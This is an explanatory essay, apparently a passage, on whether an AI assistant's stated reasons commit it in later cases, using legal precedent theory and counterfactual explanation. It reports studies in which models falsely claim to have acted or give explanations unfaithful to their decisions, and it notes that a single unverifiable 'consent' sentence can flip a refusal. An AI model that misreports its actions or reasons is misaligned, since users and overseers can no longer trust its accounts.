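# Do an AI system's stated reasons bind its future decisions?

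## What a stated reason is, and three ways it could bind a later decision

AI systems built on language models, which are programs that generate text, often explain their decisions. For *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) sent 200 harmful requests to 16 recent models and sorted the refusals by the justification they contained. Of the refusals, 70% appealed to the harm or wrongness of the request, 6% to the provider's rules and 1% to the model's inability, while 23% gave no justification. A stated reason is what a system puts into words to justify or explain a particular decision, and the cited factor is the feature of the case that the reason names. People act on stated reasons. They pay down a debt or add a missing detail, and come back expecting a different answer. Whether they should expect one depends partly on how the system produced the reason and partly on what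 anyone owes them once the system has given it.

In one invented case, a bank uses a language model as a lending assistant. The assistant declines an applicant, citing a debt ratio of 45%, the share of monthly income that goes to debt payments. The applicant could pay off some credit cards, bring the ratio down to 35% and apply again in the spring. In a second invented case, a user asks a general chat assistant to write a letter in a named person's voice. The assistant declines, and the reason it gives is that the request doesn't mention that person's consent. A minute later, the user replies that the person has consented.

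The application at 35% and the request with consent are changed cases, which are versions of the original with one or more factors altered. The research literature calls them counterfactuals. The applicant has to spend money and take months to make the change, and will return in a new conversation, perhaps after the bank has replaced the model. The letter writer only needs one sentence, which nobody can check.

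### How a model produces a decision and a reason

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) describes how the model assigns a probability to each possible next token based on the text so far, and generates text by sampling from those probabilities. Each new token joins the text, and the cycle repeats. Nothing in this procedure separates decisions from reasons, since the same sampling produces both "Declined" and "because your debt ratio is 45%".

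A model can make different decisions on the same request because chance affects its output. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) tested models on the same prompts using five random seeds, the numbers that fix the chance draws. At temperature 1.0, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, 12 to 24% of prompts flipped between refusal and compliance, depending on the model. Even at temperature 0, where the software always takes the most likely token, 5 to 12% flipped, though some of that came from errors by the automated judge that labelled the replies. Most prompts were refused consistently, and the flips were concentrated among borderline requests. A letter in someone else's voice is a borderline request, so a user who sent the same request again might well get the letter, even if there was still no consent.

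Systems also differ in whether the decision or the reason comes first. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) distinguishes systems that predict an answer and then generate an explanation from the input and the answer, systems that generate an explanation and infer the answer from it, and systems that produce both within one shared model. When the answer comes first, the explanation cannot have influenced it and can at best describe what did.

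In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) point out that an ordinary chat model must decide whether to refuse before its first token, since the reply opens with something like "Sorry" or "Sure". Reasoning models write a chain of thought before they reply, and the refusal could form anywhere along it. To test whether the chain matters, the researchers drew five chains of thought for each of 1,946 prompts from four open models, then five replies from each chain. Replies that shared a chain agreed much more closely than replies that shared only a prompt, so the chain does influence the outcome. But the influential part may look trivial. On one prompt about identity theft, a small model complied almost every time when its chain opened by trying to figure out how someone might commit the crime, and refused every time when the chain opened by noting that someone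 was asking how to commit it. A stated reason would probably not mention that difference.

A model may settle on an answer before it writes its reason, even when the reason comes first on the page. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (Datta, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) interrupted chains of thought after each sentence and made the model answer immediately. With Qwen3-4B, a small open model, the answer changed at least once in only 32% of queries, and the model wrote another 760 tokens on average after the last change. The tasks were quiz questions, mathematics, search queries and tool choice, so the figure does not carry over directly to refusals or loan decisions.

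Asking for a reason can also change the decision. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) compared models' risky choices when they gave no explanation, a one-sentence explanation or a mathematical one. The short explanation brought most conversational models closer to the choices of an idealised rational agent, but the longer one often moved them further away. The choices of more than half of the reasoning models hardly changed. A lending assistant that has to justify its decisions may therefore decide differently from the same model when it doesn't have to explain.

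A model may also have no record of the reason it gave earlier. OpenAI's developer documentation describes each text generation request as independent and stateless. A conversation continues only because the application, or a storage service behind it, supplies the earlier messages again. Consumer products add memory features, but these carry over only a selection. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, the feature does not retain every detail of every conversation. Anthropic's *Use Claude's chat search and memory to build on previous context* lists the user's role, projects, acquaintances and preferences among the things Claude remembers. Past refusals and the reasons for them are not on the list, although paying users can have Claude search old chats. So when the letter writer replies, the refusal and its reason are still in the text the model processes, but when the loan applicant returns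 in the spring, they are gone unless the bank has put the old decision in the new file.

### Which text is the reason?

A model can produce several texts that a person might take for its reason. The chain of thought is the closest to the decision, but users seldom see it. Anthropic's *Thinking* documents no setting that gives developers the raw chain of thought of a Claude model. Developers get at most a summary written by a different model.

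The user does see the explanation in the reply, such as the sentence about the debt ratio. This is a self-explanation, the model's own account of why it made the decision. The model may have generated it after the decision or alongside it.

Users can also ask a model for its general policy. In an example from *Self-CTRL* (2026), a model asked how it handles requests involving discrimination answers that it will not respond to requests that invoke discrimination. The model gives this answer and decides on actual requests separately, without seeing one when it produces the other. Similarly, if the chat assistant says that it writes in real people's voices whenever they consent, it says this in one context and handles the actual requests in another. A user can't learn much from the statement until someone compares it with what the assistant does.

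### Report, prediction and commitment

A lender's explanation, "declined because your debt ratio is 45%", can make three claims. As a report, it means that the ratio influenced the decision. As a prediction, it means that a different ratio would bring a different decision. As a commitment, it means that a different ratio ought to bring a different decision, so if the applicant returns at 35%, the lender must either approve the application or openly withdraw the reason. A second refusal at 35% would refute the prediction but not the commitment, which still exists even if the lender breaks it.

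*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that shows how reports and predictions differ in practice. The model Gemma-3-27B misdescribed the range of a small random-number function in 26 of 30 answers when the function's parameters were named "max" and "min", but in only one of 30 when they were renamed "a" and "b". The claim that renaming the parameters would change the answer is a prediction, which can be tested by making the edit. The claim that the model had relied too heavily on the parameter names is closer to a report, and the researchers do not treat such explanations as ground truth, since many are probably wrong in part. Their scoring also shows that a prediction about sampled text has to be about frequency. They count a claimed effect as real if the edit shifts the frequency of the behaviour by at least 50 percentage points, and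 as absent if the shift is 15 points or less. Understood this way, "You would be approved at 35%" is a claim about how often the system would approve the application at that figure.

Each claim can be true without the others. Suppose the debt ratio did weigh against the applicant, but a short credit history alone would have been enough for the assistant to decline. The report is then true, but the assistant declines again when the debt ratio is 35%.

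Suppose instead that the model responded to the number of open credit cards, not to the ratio. The applicant pays off two cards and closes them, so both numbers fall and the loan is approved. The stated reason gave sound advice by luck. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) notes that text resembling an explanation can help to predict decisions without being faithful to the process behind them. Strictly speaking, the decision did not depend counterfactually on the ratio, because changing the ratio and nothing else would not have changed the outcome. But borrowers cannot change one number while holding the rest of their finances still, so the prediction they can use is the looser one, that the loan will be approved if they bring the ratio down. The chat assistant is a cruder example, since its refusal may have been due to chance and any second message may be enough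 to reverse it, whether that message contains the word "consent" or just "please".

A stated reason can correctly report what caused one decision and predict later ones without creating any obligation. Suppose an assistant correctly says it refused to write a letter because the request didn't mention a person's consent, and mentioning consent reliably gets the letter written. A user who falsely types "she agreed" still has no claim to the letter. The assistant has a weakness, and its maker would be right to remove it. Much of the difficulty is that the assistant cited whether the request mentions consent, which any sentence asserting consent can change, rather than whether the person actually consented.

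*Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?* (Rastogi, 2026) reports an experiment with the same gap. Models chose between candidates and explained that they had ruled one out because its profile lacked, for example, a date of death. Rastogi then added a sentence supplying the missing fact, whether or not it was true of that candidate, and asked again. In one group of three models, the added fact shifted the choice more than an irrelevant sentence of similar length did (odds ratio 3.57), but in a second group it did not. So even the literal prediction that mentioning the missing fact will change the answer is uncertain.

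A study of promises in team chats offers a useful comparison for what a mention of consent should achieve. Wei, Shen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* that a promise belongs to the person to whom the assistant made it, and that a colleague's report that this person cancelled it does not itself cancel it. The report is evidence of what that person did, and the assistant should ask. A user's report of a third party's consent looks similar, in that it is evidence of whether the condition holds but does not by itself satisfy it.

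Finally, a commitment can still bind when the report and the prediction are both false. Suppose the bank's letter adds that applicants qualify once their ratio is under 40%, but the model never gave the ratio any weight and will decline the applicant again at 35%. The applicant who paid off the cards then has a complaint against the bank, because the bank said they would qualify and declined them anyway.

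That letter contains something close to a promise, which a bare reason lacks. *Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) defines a commitment by six elements, ⟨x, y, φ, α, ρ, δ⟩. A debtor x owes a creditor y the action α once the condition φ holds, within the window δ, unless the release ρ ends the obligation. "Your debt ratio is 45%" supplies about half of the condition. It leaves out how low the ratio must go, how long the offer lasts and who owes the approval. Getting from a reason to a commitment requires an argument about what giving reasons involves.

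### Who would be bound

Such an argument would still leave open who or what is bound. The narrowest candidate is the conversation. The philosopher David Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that people talk to a virtual entity that belongs to the memory thread of a conversation, rather than to an abstract model or a piece of hardware. Hardware is an awkward candidate because a single conversation can run on several machines, as in Chalmers's example, repeated by Beckmann and Butlin, where successive inputs go to servers in New York, Texas and California. If the conversation is what counts, the chat assistant could be bound to the user who has just supplied the consent, since the user is still talking to the same entity and the stated reason is still in the conversation. The loan applicant who returns in the spring would be dealing with a different entity.

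In a conversation, a system can also commit itself only to what it is able to do. Tang and colleagues call a promise empty if nothing in the system's tools or runtime can carry it out, as when a chatbot without a scheduler offers a reminder for tomorrow. With no tools and no information about their own limits, four small open models made empty promises or falsely claimed to have acted in 45.9% of responses; the rate for a frontier model, GPT-6.1 Sol, was 4.4%. The study reports separately on promises that wait for the user's next message, because the model runs again when the user writes. "Tell me that she consented and I will write it" is one such promise. "Apply again at 35% and I will approve you" is less reliable, because when the model runs again in the spring, it will have no record of the promise unless the bank has stored it.

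The reason could instead bind the model itself, meaning the trained weights that serve every conversation. A reason given to one applicant would then apply to every applicant with a similar file, which is roughly what people expect of a lender's criteria. Chalmers objects that one model behaves so differently from context to context that no coherent description fits it. Beckmann and Butlin think it is harder to dismiss a related candidate, the persona, which is the recurring assistant character that training gives a model.

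The next version of the model, considered alone, is a worse candidate for being bound by a stated reason, because it has different weights and often different habits. Li and colleagues found that OpenAI and Anthropic models from early 2024 apologised in more than 90% of their refusals, while models from early 2026 did so in 4% or fewer. The justifications also changed. GPT-4o gave no reason in 92% of its refusals, whereas most of the newer models in the sample mainly cited ethics. The new version never produced the old version's reasons, so if they bind it, the obligation must reach it through something that outlasts both versions, most obviously the company.

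*Chatting with Bots* (2024) examines the proxy view, on which a chatbot speaks for a principal, the person or organisation that deploys it, and the principal makes the assertion. The paper objects that a typical conversation with a chatbot has no clear principal. The view works, if at all, where an organisation deploys the chatbot to write on its behalf and endorses whatever it produces. The bank comes close to that description, since it chose the lending assistant, acts on its decisions, and will still be there in the spring. The company behind the general chat assistant fits less well, since it has hardly endorsed in advance every sentence the assistant writes for millions of strangers. It fits better when a refusal cites the company's own rules, which the company can keep or change, but the refusal to write the letter cites only the absence of consent.

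## How giving a reason can commit the giver to later cases

The idea that a reason commits the person who gives it comes mainly from law, where judges publish their reasons and later litigants quote the words back at them. The legal scholar Frederick Schauer argued for it in *Giving Reasons*, an article of 1995, and again in a textbook. Schauer (2009), in *Thinking Like a Lawyer*, reasons roughly as follows:

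1. A reason is almost always more general than the decision it supports.
2. Someone who gives a reason for one decision therefore announces, in effect, a rule that covers other cases.
3. Giving the reason leads other people to rely on it, and their reliance is reasonable, as it is when someone makes a promise.
4. It is wrong to lead people to rely on something and then undercut it. The giver therefore has a commitment, at least a presumptive one, to decide later cases in accordance with the reason.

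A reason given for one case also applies to others like it. Someone who says they are carrying an umbrella because rain is forecast implies that they would carry it on any day with that forecast. California's supreme court refused to treat a sand pile under which a boy had died as an "attractive nuisance", a hazard that lures children. It explained why sand piles in general don't qualify, so its reason covered every other sand pile in the state. Similarly, a lending assistant that declines an applicant because the debt ratio is 45% has given a reason to decline other applicants at 45%.

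Because the commitment is only presumptive, the giver can sometimes decline to follow the reason in a later case. Schauer imagines telling a friend that he gives to Oxfam because it helps to feed starving children in Africa. The friend then asks him to donate to another charity that does the same. Schauer can decline if the charities differ in some other respect, or if he has run out of money, but the friend was entitled to ask. Courts sometimes give reasons they are unwilling to follow in other cases, and lawyers who call a decision "unprincipled" usually mean something like this. In *Shelley v. Kraemer* (1948), the US Supreme Court struck down racially restrictive property covenants on the ground that private discrimination becomes the state's action whenever the state's courts enforce it. That reason would also have applied to racist conditions in wills and racially motivated trespass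 complaints, but the Court was not willing to extend it to them.

Schauer suspects that many judicial opinions, perhaps most, are not fully candid about how the judges reached their decisions. He describes a view on which many judges sense the right outcome first and look for legal support afterwards. The opinions still commit the court, because litigants rely on the words and cannot see the judge's thinking. If that is right, a language model's after-the-fact explanation of its own decision could also create a commitment, even if it misdescribes what led to the decision.

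A fair objection is that courts are a special case. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning*, Grant Lamond observes that individuals don't normally treat a past decision as a reason to decide the same way again, and feel free to reconsider it unless someone has relied on it. Institutions often follow an earlier decision whether or not they still think it was correct. This conflicts with Schauer's view less than it seems to, because Lamond is writing about past decisions and Schauer about reasons given to other people. A person can change their mind about umbrellas, but someone who cites the forecast on Monday and ignores the same forecast on Tuesday should be able to explain why. The bank is an institution in any case. The chat assistant talks like an individual but answers similar requests from many people, so its position is closer to a court's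 than to a friend's.

### Defending a reason or withdrawing it

Schauer's comparison with promising leaves it unclear what someone who gives a reason should do once they no longer believe it. The philosopher Robert Brandom's account of assertion is more helpful. In *Making It Explicit* (1994), Brandom treats asserting a claim as taking on a commitment. The speaker takes responsibility for defending the claim against appropriate challenges and permits listeners to use it as a premise in their reasoning. A speaker who can't defend the claim loses the entitlement to it and should withdraw it. The speaker is also committed to whatever follows from the claim, including consequences they haven't noticed.

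Brandom (2011), in *What Do Expressions of Preference Express*, describes actions as performances for which people can always, at least in principle, ask for and offer reasons. People can therefore ask the reason for a decision, such as a refusal, and the answer is an assertion that someone may challenge.

Suppose the chat assistant tells a user that it declined to write a letter in a real person's voice because the request doesn't mention that person's consent. The assistant has made a factual claim about the request, which anyone can check. It has also treated the omission as grounds for refusing, and that inference applies to other requests. If the user points out that yesterday the assistant wrote a letter in another real person's voice without any mention of consent, the assistant could identify a relevant difference, admit that yesterday's letter was a mistake, or give up the reason.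 Merely repeating the reason would not answer the objection. This obligation to answer doesn't require anyone to have relied on the reason, so in that respect it is easier to establish than Schauer's. But it gives the user less, because it entitles them only to an answer, not to the letter.

### Horty's reason model

Unlike Schauer and Brandom, the philosopher John Horty gives a procedure for working out which later decisions conflict with a reason. His reason model of precedent covers cases simple enough to describe as lists of factors. Mullins (2026) sets out the model's definitions in *Distinguishing and Reinterpreting in the Reason Model of Precedent*.

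A factor is a relevant fact that favours one of two outcomes, and a reason is any set of factors that favour the same outcome. A decided case is a triple ⟨X, R, s⟩, where X is the set of all the factors present, s is the outcome, and R is the reason the court gave. R must consist of factors in X that favour s. Each case produces a ranking of reasons:

*U ranks below V if U consists of factors in X that favour the losing side, and V favours the winning side and contains every factor in R.*

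The stated reason therefore outranks the opposing factors that were present, alone or in combination. Any reason for the same outcome that includes the stated reason and adds further factors outranks them too. A record of cases is inconsistent if it ranks one reason both above and below another. If the record is consistent, a court may make a new decision for a given reason only if adding that decision keeps it consistent. If no decision for one side would pass this test, the court must decide for the other.

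Applying this to the letter requires a small change to the example. The assistant cited something missing from the request, and missing factors are awkward to handle. Prakken, in *A Formal Analysis of some Factor- and Precedent-based Accounts of Precedential Constraint*, investigates the difference between a factor that is absent and one that is negated, and it matters here, since a request that is silent about consent is not the same as one that reports a refusal of consent. So suppose the assistant refuses because the letter would be in the voice of a real named person. Two factors favour writing it: the letter is educational, and it uses only public information. In Horty's notation the case is

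⟨{real named person, educational, public information}, {real named person}, refuse⟩.

The refusal ranks "real named person" above "educational", above "public information", and above the pair.

A second user asks for an educational letter in a real person's voice, this time drawing on private details. The only factor in its favour is "educational". If the assistant wrote the letter for that reason, it would rank "educational" above "real named person", reversing the ranking in its first refusal. It must therefore refuse. It must also refuse if all three original factors are present and there is a further factor against the letter, such as a plan to send it to the person's employer.

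A third user's request has all the original factors, but this time the person has consented. Consent played no part in the first case, so the first refusal did not rank it. The assistant may write the letter, citing consent, or refuse again, citing the real named person, and the record stays consistent either way. But it may not write the letter and cite only the educational purpose. Mullins gives an example with the same structure. An airline kept a passenger's crocodile off a flight, and a court upheld the ban because the animal was a safety or hygiene risk, even though it was on a leash or in a cage. A later court considers a dog that poses the same risk and is also restrained, but is the passenger's assistance animal. The court may rule for the passenger because the dog is an assistance animal, but not because it is on a leash.

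The assistant's choice in the third case settles what the first case left open. If it writes the letter because the user has consent, it must also write one for the next user who has consent, unless that request raises a new factor against doing so. If it refuses, it has ranked "real named person" above consent, and consent alone will no longer be enough to get a letter.

### The commitment is lopsided

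Under Horty's model, a stated reason commits the giver to less than the letter writer and the loan applicant probably assumed. It constrains later decisions in which the cited factor is still present, but has very little bearing on cases where that factor is gone, because uncited factors may remain.

Suppose the original letter also asked its reader for money, and the assistant didn't mention this. The user then rewrites the letter for an invented character. The appeal for money is still there, and nothing in the record ranks it against the educational purpose or the use of public information. The assistant can therefore refuse again, citing the appeal for money, without contradicting itself. Similarly, the bank can cite the applicant's short credit history to refuse the loan again when the debt ratio is 35%. The bank could not defend a second refusal if no factor against the loan remained,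 but the applicant can't tell from "your debt ratio is 45%" whether one does.

So the commitment the applicant cares about, that the bank will approve the loan at 35% or openly withdraw its reason, requires more than the generality of reasons. The ratio must also have been the only obstacle, or the bank must have given the applicant good grounds to think it was. A letter that adds "you will qualify under 40%" gives such grounds. Arguably, so does naming a single factor when an applicant asks what they would have to change. Whether a reason given on its own does so depends partly on what the law requires a lender to disclose.

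The uncited factors matter in another way, because by naming only "real named person", the assistant implied that this factor was enough to outweigh everything in the letter's favour, with or without the appeal for money. *Bridging Case-based Reasoning in Law and Reasoning about Classifiers* (Liu, Lorini and colleagues, 2022) makes this explicit by translating Horty's model into a logic of classifiers, which are functions from features to decisions. In the translation, each precedent requires the classifier to reach the same outcome in a stripped-down case that contains only the stated reason and the opposing factors. The classifier must also keep an outcome when factors favouring that outcome are added or factors against it are removed. Liu and colleagues prove that a record of cases is consistent if and only if some classifier covering every combination of factors meets all these requirements.

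This suggests a way to test a lender's stated reason without waiting for the applicant to improve the debt ratio. The tester leaves the ratio at 45%, replaces the short credit history with a long one, and keeps everything that counted in the applicant's favour. If the assistant now approves the loan, the ratio was not enough by itself to justify a refusal, and the stated reason was too strong.

A short reason therefore binds its giver in more later cases. An assistant that listed every factor against the letter would bind itself only in later cases where all of those factors are present. Schauer describes courts that keep their reasons narrow to preserve their freedom, and he cites the loss of flexibility as one reason the law doesn't always require reasons. An assistant that refuses in one line does the opposite of these courts, though it probably gains nothing from the broader commitment.

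All of this assumes that the record of past decisions is consistent. A language model's record may not be, since *The Instability of Safety* found that some models refused a prompt on one run and complied with it on another. *When Precedents Clash* (2024) notes that in the standard model of precedent, an inconsistent record cannot force any new decision. Its approach lets a court discard a decision that ignored a binding ruling from a higher court. For a chat assistant, the company's published policy might take the place of the higher court's ruling, so that the company could set aside decisions that conflict with it as errors. Without such an authority, whenever a user cites an earlier refusal, someone else could cite an earlier case in which the assistant complied.

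### Holism about reasons

Horty's model gives every factor a fixed direction, and Schauer's first premise seems to need something similar. The philosopher Jonathan Dancy denies that reasons work this way. In *Ethics Without Principles* (2004), he defends holism, the view that a feature can be a reason for something in one case and no reason, or even a reason against it, in another. For example, if an object looks red, that is normally a reason to believe it is red. But if you know you have taken a drug that makes blue things look red and red things look blue, it is a reason to believe the object is blue.

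Similar reversals are common in requests to an assistant. If a request concerns a real, named person, that is a reason not to invent a letter from them, but a reason to help with a bibliography of their published speeches, since readers can check the entries. If holism is true, a reason in one case need not be a reason in another, so an assistant that ignores its earlier reason in a new case hasn't necessarily contradicted itself.

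How far giving a reason commits someone to later cases depends on how much reasons vary from case to case. In *Particularism and Presumptive Reasons* (2002), Garrett Cullity defends a weak particularism on which some considerations can count for an action in one case and against it in another, while others don't vary in this way. He also describes presumptive reasons, which settle what someone ought to do unless something defeats them. Mark Schroeder argues in *Holism, Weight, and Undercutting* (2011) that the variation needs explaining, and that the explanations are general. For example, if a drug explains why looking red is no longer evidence of being red, that explanation applies to anyone who has taken it. An AI assistant that sets aside an earlier reason can likewise be asked for a general explanation, which will also apply to further cases.

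Schroeder's reply seems strong enough to save Schauer's argument, because Schauer claims only that giving a reason creates a presumptive commitment. Holism implies that a reason need not weigh the same way in every later case, but when it weighs differently, the giver must still identify what has changed.

The letter case above treated consent as a factor in favour of writing, which competes with "real named person" and might lose. Consent could instead be what Dancy calls a disabler, a condition that stops some other feature from being a reason at all. Horty's factors don't distinguish these two roles. If the only worry about real people was that the assistant would attribute words to them without permission, consent removes the worry, and an assistant that refuses again for the same reason is citing something that no longer counts. A user with genuine consent would then have a stronger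 claim than Horty's model gives them.

### Distinguishing and reinterpreting

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a common-law court need not follow a precedent that appears to apply if it can point to a difference in the facts. This is called distinguishing, and it leaves the precedent in place. Suppose a court has ruled that people who receive trust property as a gift, in breach of the trust, must give it back. A later court may let a recipient keep the property because the recipient relied on the gift, for instance by using it as security for a loan. The new ruling must retain the factors in the old one and add to them, and it must still support the result of the earlier case. Courts must therefore either follow a precedent or distinguish it.

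An assistant that refused to write the educational letter could later narrow its reason to "a real named person who has not consented", but not to "a real named person, unless the letter is educational", because that exception would have allowed the letter it refused.

Because no two requests are identical, an assistant might always be able to find a difference between a new request and an earlier one. Schauer, in *On Treating Unlike Cases Alike*, agrees that any two cases are alike in some respects and different in others, and that someone has to decide which differences count. He thinks precedent is useful largely because it makes courts ignore some differences, even relevant ones. A reason firmly commits its giver in central cases, but its wording rarely settles how far beyond them the commitment extends. In a well-known case discussed in the encyclopedia entry, a manufacturer was liable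 to someone who fell ill after drinking ginger beer from a bottle with a decomposing snail in it. The ruling might have covered only drinks, or anything people consume, or any article that can injure people when its maker is careless. Similarly, it is unclear whether "real named person" covers Napoleon, or a user who wants a letter in their own voice.

A more serious difficulty, raised by Mullins, is that courts sometimes avoid a precedent by reinterpreting it, treating a fact that the earlier court never relied on as though it had been necessary to the outcome. The assistant would be doing this if it agreed to write an educational letter in a real person's voice, from public information, and explained that it had really refused the first letter because that one asked for money. Mullins shows that if courts may do this without limit, the reason model becomes equivalent to what Horty calls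 the result model. Under the result model, a precedent binds only when the new case is at least as strong for the winning side, meaning that it has all the factors that favoured that side and no new ones against it. The court's stated reason then does not constrain later decisions.

Mullins responds by classifying reinterpretation as a limited form of overruling, not as distinguishing. This seems right for an assistant too. If it says "I gave the wrong reason before," it openly withdraws the old reason, and the user can ask what the new one covers. If it may quietly redescribe its old reasons whenever they become inconvenient, those reasons commit it to nothing beyond the results it reached. The danger is probably greater with language models than with judges, since a model can generate a plausible-sounding difference between almost any two requests in seconds.

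Still, reason-givers need some way to depart from the reasons they have given. Sherwin (2006), in *Judges as Rulemakers*, summarises Schauer's own worry that the case in front of a judge looks more typical than it is. The judge then states a reason that suits this case but fits later ones badly, and precedent entrenches the mistake. Sherwin shares the worry but thinks that consulting earlier cases helps to correct the bias. She recommends that courts decide on narrow grounds and treat their rules as tentative until the rules have proved sound in a significant number of cases. A reason that a chat assistant generates for a single request has not been tested in this way.

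### Can a language model undertake a commitment?

Schauer and Brandom were writing about courts and people, and philosophers disagree about whether a language model can take part in the practice they describe. Patrick Butlin and Emanuel Viebahn argue in *AI Assertion* that it currently can't. In their view, an entity makes assertions only if its outputs have the function of describing things and other agents can sanction it. Training for accuracy may give a model's outputs that function, but the sanctions requirement is harder to meet. Assertion is a social practice governed by norms, and Butlin and Viebahn do not think users can hold a language model to those norms as they hold each other. A bad rating may influence how a company trains the next model, but it hardly penalizes the assistant that gave the reason.

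Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever take the opposite side in *Going Whole Hog* (2025). They argue that chatbots literally answer questions and make suggestions, and that anything that answers questions has knowledge, and with it beliefs and intentions. If they are right, a chatbot can probably commit itself too.

Brandom's account of assertion gives some support to the same conclusion without relying on the claims about mental states. Brandom treats commitment as a status that speakers attribute to one another as they keep track of a conversation. Within one conversation, an assistant can be challenged on its reason and can defend or withdraw it. But an assistant that abandons its reason whenever a user objects is not responding to the quality of the challenge, and one with no record of its reason can't defend or withdraw it later. An assistant's commitments therefore look short-lived and rather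 weak, even on this generous account.

*Chatting with Bots* considers how children come to make assertions and suggests that chatbots make proto-assertions, which resemble assertions but do not fully qualify. This fits the letter case reasonably well. The user can question the assistant about its reason and sometimes get a sensible answer, but would be unwise to rely on that reason as they would on a person's word.

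Horty's test applies to any list of decisions and reasons, whichever side of this argument is right, so a bank can check its lending assistant's record without deciding whether the assistant has beliefs. Somebody does have to be responsible for repairing an inconsistent record, and courts offer a useful precedent. A judge who joins a court inherits the reasons of judges who have left, because the commitment belongs to the court. The bank could likewise accept responsibility for its assistant's reasons, whether or not the assistant can make commitments itself.

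## What changing a cited factor should do: counterfactual explanations and recourse

A bank that takes responsibility for its assistant's reasons has to know what those reasons imply about changed cases, and the word "because" leaves this open. When the lending assistant declines an application "because your debt ratio is 45%", the ratio may have been any of the following:

- a *necessary* factor: with a lower ratio and the rest of the file the same, the assistant would have approved the loan;
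- a *sufficient* factor: at that ratio, the assistant would have declined whatever else the file contained;
- a *contributing* factor: the ratio counted against the applicant, whether or not it settled the matter.

An applicant who pays off credit cards to reverse a denial is assuming that the cited ratio was necessary for it. If the ratio was only sufficient or contributing, something else in the file may still lead to a denial.

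Suppose the assistant decides as if it were applying the following formula, with income in thousands of dollars and the debt ratio in percent, and approves any application that scores 0 or more:

*score = 0.05 × income + 0.5 × years in current job − 0.10 × debt ratio*

The applicant earns $40,000, has held the same job for three years and has a ratio of 45%, so the score is 2.0 + 1.5 − 4.5 = −1.0. A ratio of 35% would have raised the score to 0, enough for the loan, so the actual ratio was necessary for the refusal when compared with 35%. It was not necessary when compared with 40%, because the score would still have been −0.5. The ratio was also not sufficient for the refusal, because someone with the same ratio and job history but an income of $60,000 scores 0 and gets the loan.

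By the same reasoning, the applicant's income was also necessary. The length of the job was too, since five years instead of three would also bring the score to 0. The bank could truthfully have named any one of these factors. Calling the ratio a contributing factor is a much weaker claim, because every ratio above zero lowers the score. A ratio of 5%, for example, takes half a point off a successful applicant's score.

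### Refusals with several sufficient grounds

Fixed rules work differently from scores. Suppose the bank instead declines everyone whose debt ratio is above 40% and everyone with less than two years of credit history. An applicant with a ratio of 45% and one year of history fails both rules. Each failure is sufficient for refusal, so neither is necessary. If the applicant only pays off the cards or only waits a year, the assistant declines again. Approval requires both changes. A tester who changed one factor at a time would wrongly conclude that neither mattered.

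The same goes for the letter that also asked its reader for money, if either feature alone was enough for a refusal. The assistant can spare the user a second refusal by naming both grounds or saying that there are others.

Readers often can't tell from the wording of a reason whether the factors it cites were necessary for the decision or only sufficient, even with simple rule-based programs. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) discusses an early program that recommended a tax cut because two preconditions were met, high inflation and a trade deficit. If these are preconditions, removing either one would remove the recommendation. The paper compares this with MYCIN, a medical program with a rule that identified a bacterium as *Neisseria* from its staining and shape. A sample with a different shape could still count as *Neisseria*,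 so the two conditions were sufficient but not necessary. Both programs' reasons could have been worded as "because of A and B".

### The nearest case with a different outcome

Wachter and colleagues propose giving people counterfactual explanations, which describe how the facts would have had to differ for the decision to be different. In their example, a lender tells an applicant that it refused a loan because their income was £30,000, and that it would have offered one if their income had been £45,000. The second half of this explanation implies that the low income was necessary for the refusal, and it gives the comparison value that a bare reason leaves out.

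Many changes might reverse a decision, so the method looks for the smallest. If *x* is the applicant's data, *f* the decision rule and *d* a measure of distance, the counterfactual *x\** is

*x\* = argmin d(x, x′), over all x′ such that f(x′) = approve.*

In words, it is the nearest case that the system would approve. Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi (2026) write in *Beyond Robust Algorithmic Recourse* that this definition remains popular in research on the subject. To find such a case for a neural network, Wachter and colleagues minimise λ(*f*(*x′*) − *y′*)² + *d*(*x*, *x′*), where *y′* is the score they want to reach. They raise the weight λ step by step until the result is close enough to that score.

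The choice of distance matters a good deal. Wachter and colleagues suggest

*d(x, x′) = Σₖ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ,*

where MADₖ, the median absolute deviation, measures how widely feature *k* varies in the data. A change to a feature that varies widely counts as small. The measure also favours solutions that alter only a few features, which are easier to explain to people.

For the loan applicant, suppose the median absolute deviations are 8 points for the debt ratio, $15,000 for income and 3 years for time in the job. Cutting the ratio by 10 points is then a distance of 10/8 = 1.25, raising income by $20,000 is 1.33, and staying two more years in the job is 0.67. The extra two years are the nearest counterfactual, so the bank would tell the applicant that they needed two more years in the job. At another bank, whose customers' job histories vary less, the deviation for time in the job might be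 one year. Two more years would then be a distance of 2, and the bank would tell the applicant about the debt ratio instead, even though the scoring formula and the applicant's circumstances were identical. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, object to this kind of scaling. They argue that a year of work might be equivalent to $5,000 of income when scaled by one lender's data and $10,000 when scaled by a competitor's, and that neither figure need match how hard the change would be for the applicant.

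Wachter and colleagues tried several distances on a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their entrance exam, earlier grades and race. They asked what each student would have needed for an average prediction. With an ordinary squared distance, the answers included impossible grade averages such as −1.6 and 8.4. With the weighted distance, the method left earlier grades alone and changed the exam score. For the black students in the sample, it also changed race, which revealed that the predictions depended on race. But they point out that a counterfactual that leaves race alone is no evidence that race was irrelevant, because it describes only some of the facts on which the decision depends. Likewise, an applicant who hears that a ratio of 35% would have been enough doesn't learn whether income mattered.

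The nearest counterfactual can also be useless as an explanation. Image classifiers may change their answer after alterations too slight for a person to see, and searching for such alterations is mathematically almost the same as searching for a counterfactual. For a chat assistant, the smallest edit that turns a refusal into a letter might be a comma. Wachter and colleagues conclude that a counterfactual should come from a world that is possible as well as close. A request with a different comma is possible, so language models seem to need a stricter condition, that the edit change something that could count as a reason.

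### Changes a person can make

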